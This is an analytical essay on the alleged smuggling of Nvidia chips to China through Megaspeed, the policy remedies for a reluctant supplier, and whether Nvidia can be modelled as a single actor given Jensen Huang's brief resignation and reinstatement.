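Bloomberg found that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off, as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Server makers or resellers may have supplied these chips from stock they had already bought. The imports show that a supplier's blacklist depends on its distributors' willingness to follow it. They do not show that the chips went on to China or that Nvidia knew about the imports.

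The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged three men with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. One of the three, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the server maker Super Micro. Another, Shuwei Shao, allegedly paid for servers and used his own companies to hide who was buying them. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that the scheme allegedly used replica servers to deceive American inspectors, and that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military.

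No court has ruled on these charges. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Justice Department describes the other two as fugitives. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). According to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026), the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

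Huang changed his account of smuggling when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He now believed, to his regret, that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, Forlini reports. But he said that Nvidia had complied with the law and that the companies using the smuggled computers were not its customers. The leak probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", he said. He had "great confidence" in Nvidia's direct customers and did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips, CBS News reports.

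Nvidia cannot see everything its customers' customers do. But Teter told the House committees that Nvidia had blocked several proposed deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would receive the servers. Nvidia can evidently investigate a server maker's customers when it has reason to. The difficulty is getting it to do so routinely, including when the buyer is large and growing.

Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. He had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive, which he said continued after Nvidia cut the company off. Her alleged intelligence links led to his brief resignation, but he testified that he had never had any sign that she might be linked to Chinese intelligence. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether federal officials had questioned him about chip smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall."

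### How much smuggling there is

Beyond Megaspeed, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through several channels, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. The CAIS Action Fund gives an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. That figure is uncertain, and CSET considers the diversion indisputable but its exact volume unknown.

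Smugglers have allegedly deceived TSMC as well as Nvidia. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A foundry is better placed than Nvidia to notice such deception because it receives a chip's design before making the chip, although the design may not reveal who will use it.

The sums involved in smuggling are small for Nvidia. Prosecutors valued the servers in the case against Liaw at more than $2.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026). Even if all of that had gone to Nvidia, it would equal about two days of its recent revenue. Nvidia therefore has little to gain from tolerating smugglers, but if its managers respond mainly to revenue, they also have little reason to spend much time looking for them.

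### Checks that work on a reluctant supplier

Governments can try to make a supplier more careful, or they can arrange checks that do not depend on its care.

| Remedy | What the supplier must contribute | What happens if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for diverted chips | Care in choosing and checking customers | Works if officials can find diverted chips themselves |
| Outside auditors | Sales records and a way to identify each chip | Fails unless the law compels access |
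| Hidden trackers and surprise inspections | Nothing | Works, but for few shipments |
| Location checks run by a third party | Keys and firmware | Works only if export licences depend on them |
| A standard shared by several suppliers | Agreement on common methods | Fails if voluntary, but a law could impose it |

If a supplier is liable only when it knows its chips are going to a forbidden buyer, it has some incentive not to investigate. Making it liable whenever its chips reach such a buyer would remove that incentive, but could also punish a careful company that skilful smugglers had deceived. To protect itself, the supplier might stop selling in whole regions. Rudometkin already worries that the new export rules vilify South-East Asia as a whole, including customers who have passed proper checks.

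Either kind of liability works only if officials have a reasonable chance of detecting violations. In the earlier example, if officials caught half of all cases instead of a tenth, the penalty needed to deter a supplier with no other buyers would fall from $15 billion to $3 billion. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) suggests that BIS require companies to notify it when they export, re-export or transfer ownership of controlled chips. Officials could then see which buyer last had a missing chip without relying on the designer's records.

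An auditor could compare a supplier's sales with the chips actually in customers' data centres. The White House Accord already provides for outside auditors, but they examine AI models. An auditor that the supplier chooses and pays has its own conflict of interest, as does a customer that audits itself. In November, Megaspeed announced an audit of its own inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Results from auditors chosen by Singapore or the United States would be more convincing.

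Governments can also act without telling the supplier. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Hidden trackers are useful for building a criminal case, but officials could not use them to follow millions of chips. Surprise inspections are similarly limited in scale, and the alleged replica servers suggest that hardware that merely looks right can fool inspectors. A replica would fail if inspectors could request a signed reply from the chips in each server. Inspections therefore work better with the designer's help, though officials can carry them out without it.

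The government can compel that help simply by refusing export licences for chips without a working location check. A reluctant supplier could still build the check badly, for instance with a key that smugglers can extract. Officials would need independent experts to test it, much as they required an outside laboratory to test the H200 before export to China. CSET's proposed third party could then run the system, so that the supplier could not quietly ignore its results.

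A standard shared by Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers would reduce each supplier's risk of losing customers to a less careful rival. It would also let outside researchers look for flaws in one design instead of several. But the association best placed to organise it has opposed mandatory tracking, and Huawei would have no reason to join. Suppliers might also agree to a weak standard, hoping to avoid a stricter law.

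An international agreement to limit AI would demand much more of suppliers than an anti-smuggling law. A limit on large training runs could threaten much of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, whereas smuggling accounts for a tiny part of it. Officials would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. China would also have to trust keys and firmware from an American company whose chips its regulators already suspect. Publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, would help both sides check the software, but they would still need a way to test the hardware for themselves.

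## Is a company coherent enough to be modelled as one actor?

An analyst can treat Nvidia as one actor for decisions that would probably be the same whoever ran it, such as how much factory capacity to reserve. Treating it as one actor is less safe for its dealings with the White House, which have depended heavily on its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang's 11-day absence between his resignation and return in November 2026 was only a brief test of this distinction.

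### What "Nvidia wants" can hide

A sentence such as "Nvidia wants to sell chips to China" treats thousands of people as one actor. A sales manager may earn a bonus on each order, while the general counsel would have to answer to prosecutors if the order broke the law. Shareholders can disagree too. A pension fund that also owns shares in Amazon and Microsoft has less reason than Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to want Nvidia to charge those companies high prices.

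Economists often reply that competition makes a company behave as if it had a single aim, because a firm whose departments pursue different aims loses business to better-run firms. *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (Debra Satz and John Ferejohn, 1994) similarly argues that the assumption of rational choice works better for firms in competitive markets than for consumers, because the market disciplines firms whatever their managers are thinking.

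Competitive pressure is a weaker reason to model Nvidia as one actor, because a company with a gross margin of about 75 percent can make expensive mistakes for years before a rival threatens its survival. The dominance that makes Nvidia worth including in a model also gives its managers more room to disagree or follow their own preferences.

### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison addressed the same problem in governments in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 three times, using a different model each time.

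Graham Allison's rational-actor model treats a government as one person who compares the options and picks the best. On this account, the United States blockaded Cuba because a blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an air strike.

Allison's organisational model treats a government's actions as the output of departments following routines. Soviet crews left their missile sites in Cuba uncamouflaged, even though the operation was secret. Allison suggests that they built the sites as they always had at home, where they had never needed to hide them.

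In the bargaining model, which Allison calls governmental politics, a decision results from a contest between individuals with different jobs and amounts of influence. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American military chiefs wanted an air strike, several civilian advisers preferred a blockade, and the outcome depended on who persuaded the president.

The three models predict different behaviour from a chip supplier that suspects a customer of diverting chips. A rational actor drops the customer sooner if the expected penalty rises or if chips are so scarce that another buyer will take them.

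An organisation drops a customer when an event such as a failed site visit or a letter from the government triggers a procedure. Until then, its sales system may keep accepting orders that the organisation would reject if it calculated carefully. Departments may also act at different times, which may be why officials, Huang and Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter each gave a different date for the company's break with Megaspeed. Faulty memories or a wish to look prompt could also explain the different dates.

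If the decision is a bargain among executives, the outcome depends on who takes part. The head of regional sales might want to keep the customer, the general counsel might want to drop it, and the finance chief might have promised investors a certain amount of revenue. They could settle on a compromise that none of them proposed, such as filling existing orders but refusing new ones.

To get suppliers to drop suspicious customers sooner, officials would therefore raise the penalty under the rational-actor model, require regular inspections under the organisational model, and give compliance staff more power under the bargaining model. Nvidia is now recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to a committee of the board. That reporting line hardly matters in the rational-actor model, but it could matter a lot in the bargaining model, because the officer could oppose a sale without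 depending on Huang for support.

Stephen Krasner objected to Allison's approach in a 1972 article, *Are Bureaucracies Important?* He argued that presidents choose most of the people who do the bargaining, so the result largely reflects what the president wants. The objection applies well to Nvidia, whose co-founder has led it for 33 years. Allison's more detailed models are also harder for outsiders to use, because they require knowledge of a company's procedures and private arguments, which analysts rarely have unless a court or legislature forces the company to disclose them.

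### How a group can have aims of its own

A company may have aims even when people inside it disagree. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that represents how the world is, has goals for how it should be, and acts on both. They argue that a group can meet this definition, and that its beliefs and goals need not match those of most of its members.

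Suppose three executives have agreed to drop a customer if it is probably diverting chips and if continuing to supply it would expose the company to prosecution. (The case is invented, but its structure is List and Pettit's.)

| Executive | Customer is probably diverting? | Company risks prosecution? | Drop the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General counsel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of sales | Yes | No | No |
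| Finance chief | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes are inconsistent even though each executive's own views are consistent. A majority accepts each condition for dropping the customer, but a majority also votes to keep the customer. If the executives vote only on the two conditions and apply the rule to the results, the company drops the customer even though two of the three would have kept it.

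List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. For questions linked in this way, no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives each member equal weight, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these requirements. It can settle the conditions first and let them decide the conclusion, as a written compliance policy might, or it can let one person decide everything.

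Both solutions can make a company predictable, but they support different models. A company that follows its policy will probably behave much the same under a new chief executive. If one person decides everything, the company's aims are that person's aims and are likely to change when that person leaves.

### Dennett's standard

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that it is reasonable to treat something as an agent if doing so lets us reliably predict its behaviour. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can anticipate many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its program.

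Treating Nvidia as an agent meets this standard only if it gives an analyst predictions that a simpler account would miss. If fitting the facts were enough, the standard would be too easy to meet. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which someone could describe as wanting to stay where it is. The description is accurate but useless, since everybody already expects a lectern to stay put.

Modelling Nvidia as one actor has worked for predicting its chip designs. If Nvidia wants to keep its Chinese sales, it should respond to a performance limit on exports by building a chip just below it, which it has done repeatedly. An analyst could predict this without knowing who won the argument inside the company. The same assumption is less useful for predicting the 25 percent share of revenue that Nvidia agreed to pay for its H200 licences. Any profitable company would have wanted a lower share,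 but the figure came out of a conversation between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump.

### Eleven days without Huang

A dominant chip supplier can reasonably be modelled as one actor on questions its senior management decides, such as how to respond to export controls. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 there, which were designed to comply with the new limits. When the rules were tightened a year later to cover those chips, it developed the H20. These responses required its design and sales teams to work toward the same goal. The model is probably less reliable for decisions made lower in the company. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963) describes firms as coalitions whose members have conflicting goals that are never fully reconciled. A sales team might, for example,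 pursue a customer that compliance staff would prefer to refuse.

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | Nvidia's independent directors announce that they have hired outside lawyers to investigate |
| 12 | Huang resigns as president, chief executive and director |
| 17 | The board's chair, Harvey Jones, says it does not intend to reinstate him |
| 23 | The board votes unanimously to reinstate him |

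Colette Kress, the finance chief, ran the company in the meantime, and Jones became the board's first chair. When Huang left, Nvidia said it expected its operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption. According to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026), the board also hired a search firm to find a permanent successor.

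Nvidia's supply policy did not noticeably change. On 17 November Nvidia announced new agreements with several manufacturers. One of them, Kinsus, makes substrates, the bases that connect packaged chips to their circuit boards, and plans to expand its production for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Three weeks earlier, under Huang, Nvidia had announced similar deals with six suppliers (Uko 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). One reason for the continuity may be that Debora Shoquist has run the company's operations for about two decades (Nvidia 2026, *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future*).

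There is no public sign that Kress cancelled or reduced an investment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that some investors had feared Nvidia's support for other AI companies would weaken or collapse without Huang.

Export policy did change. While Huang was away, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, and a week after his return it began requiring overseas neoclouds to use its location software. But China was already blocking most of the H200s, and there is no sign that Huang restarted the shipments. Pressure from Congress and investigators explains these changes better than who was chief executive does.

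Eleven days is too short to show how much Huang matters. At its recent rate of sales, Nvidia would have taken in about $14 billion in that time, nearly all of it from orders placed before he left. The agreements announced on 17 November must have been under negotiation while he was in charge, and Kinsus does not expect its full additional capacity until the third quarter of 2028. An interim chief executive also has good reason not to change a strategy that a permanent successor may want to keep. If Huang's judgement affects which products Nvidia designs or which developers it finances, the effects of losing him would take years to appear.

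### The firm, its chief executive or a coalition

The board's reversal is more revealing than anything Nvidia did under Kress. The directors had opened an investigation, accepted Huang's resignation and publicly ruled out his return. Six days later, with the investigation unfinished, they voted unanimously to bring him back.

Trump and Elon Musk wanted Huang back by 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang later told senators that Trump phoned him twice during his absence, once to ask after his family and say he would be delighted if Huang returned. Ewall-Wice (2026), in the Daily Beast, also reports Huang's testimony that Vice President JD Vance called and offered the board access to the administration, which would provide assurances that Huang's return posed no national-security risk.

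Accounts differ about who approached whom. Representative Ro Khanna, who questioned Huang in the House, says Huang told lawmakers that Vance himself telephoned the board (Lotz, 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*). Trump said the board had asked him for an assurance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*), and also that he had "convinced" the directors (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). Nvidia said only that the board had received input from senior levels of the government.

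These accounts could all be partly true, but who acted first matters for a model. If the directors asked for help, they may already have wanted Huang back and needed the government to remove an obstacle. If officials acted first, the administration helped choose the head of a company it regulates. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes officials strategising over a weekend before the vote, so the administration's role probably wasn't purely passive.

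An analyst could still explain the reversal by treating Nvidia as a single rational actor. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, and they rose by roughly 34 percent on the day Huang returned. A board that cared only about shareholders had a strong reason to take him back once the government had vouched for him. But if the directors had kept him out, the analyst could have said that Nvidia was protecting itself from investigators and Congress. Because the single-actor explanation fits either outcome so easily, it would not have helped anyone predict the vote.

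The rise in the share price is also an unreliable measure of Huang's own importance. Investors may have been pleased to get him back, relieved that the uncertainty was over, or encouraged by how far the president would go for the company.

Huang's importance is clearest in the company's dealings with Trump. He told House investigators that Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were his two main contacts in the administration, and that he usually took Trump's calls alone. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also routinely deleted messages and could not recall whether these included any from Trump or Lutnick. Nvidia's directors may therefore not know everything Huang said. Teter and other lobbyists also spoke to officials, but Huang negotiated the prices of the licences.

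It makes sense to model Huang separately from Nvidia in those negotiations, because he now has a personal reason not to offend the president that another chief executive would not have. He denied that Trump had made a deal with him or expected anything in return, and nothing public contradicts that. But even without a deal, he might agree to a demand that the board would have preferred to resist, because he owes his job partly to Trump.

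Nvidia and the administration are better modelled as two allied actors than as one, because their alliance holds on some decisions and fails on others. They both wanted Huang back, but the administration issued its rule on remote access while he was away, and it has refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. Trump also had some aims that Nvidia's directors would not necessarily share. When asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, he said "Probably so", but that the long term mattered more.

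The alliance may also harm Nvidia without harming Trump. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI expects a trade in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia and Congress gets more control over chip exports, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026).

### Leadership at TSMC and ASML

TSMC and ASML provide better evidence because their leadership changes lasted longer than 11 days. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, retired in April 2024, along with Martin van den Brink, who had led its technology for decades. Wennink's successor, Christophe Fouquet, continued to question the case for tighter export controls, and the company continued to comply with them. A model that treated ASML, rather than Wennink, as the actor would have needed little revision.

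TSMC's policy evidently did not depend on the opinion of its founder, Morris Chang. He retired in 2018, and two years later his successors announced the company's first factory in Arizona. In 2022 Chang said that the American effort to expand domestic chipmaking would be an expensive exercise in futility, but TSMC went on to enlarge its plans there many times over.

But Chang's earlier return to TSMC suggests that a leader can matter. He stepped down as chief executive in 2005, returned in June 2009 and more than doubled capital spending the following year. The recovery from the financial crisis would have justified some of that increase under any chief executive. Still, the effect of his return took a year or more to become visible, and an analyst would have to watch Nvidia without Huang for roughly as long to judge whether his absence mattered.

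### The same problem in states and AI developers

AI developers are no more united than chip suppliers. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 and agreed within five days to reinstate him, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Researchers still model AI developers as single players. The race game that Pham and colleagues gave to language models has each company make one choice per round and leaves out disagreement within companies.

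States are even harder to treat as one actor. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that while the president was vouching for Huang, the Justice and Commerce departments were investigating whether buyers of Nvidia's chips had illegally sent them on to China, and Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms. Members of both parties in Congress were trying to limit sales that the administration had licensed. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless model the United States as one actor choosing between racing and pausing. That may be a reasonable simplification, but anyone who accepts it needs a reason other than internal disagreement to leave Nvidia out.
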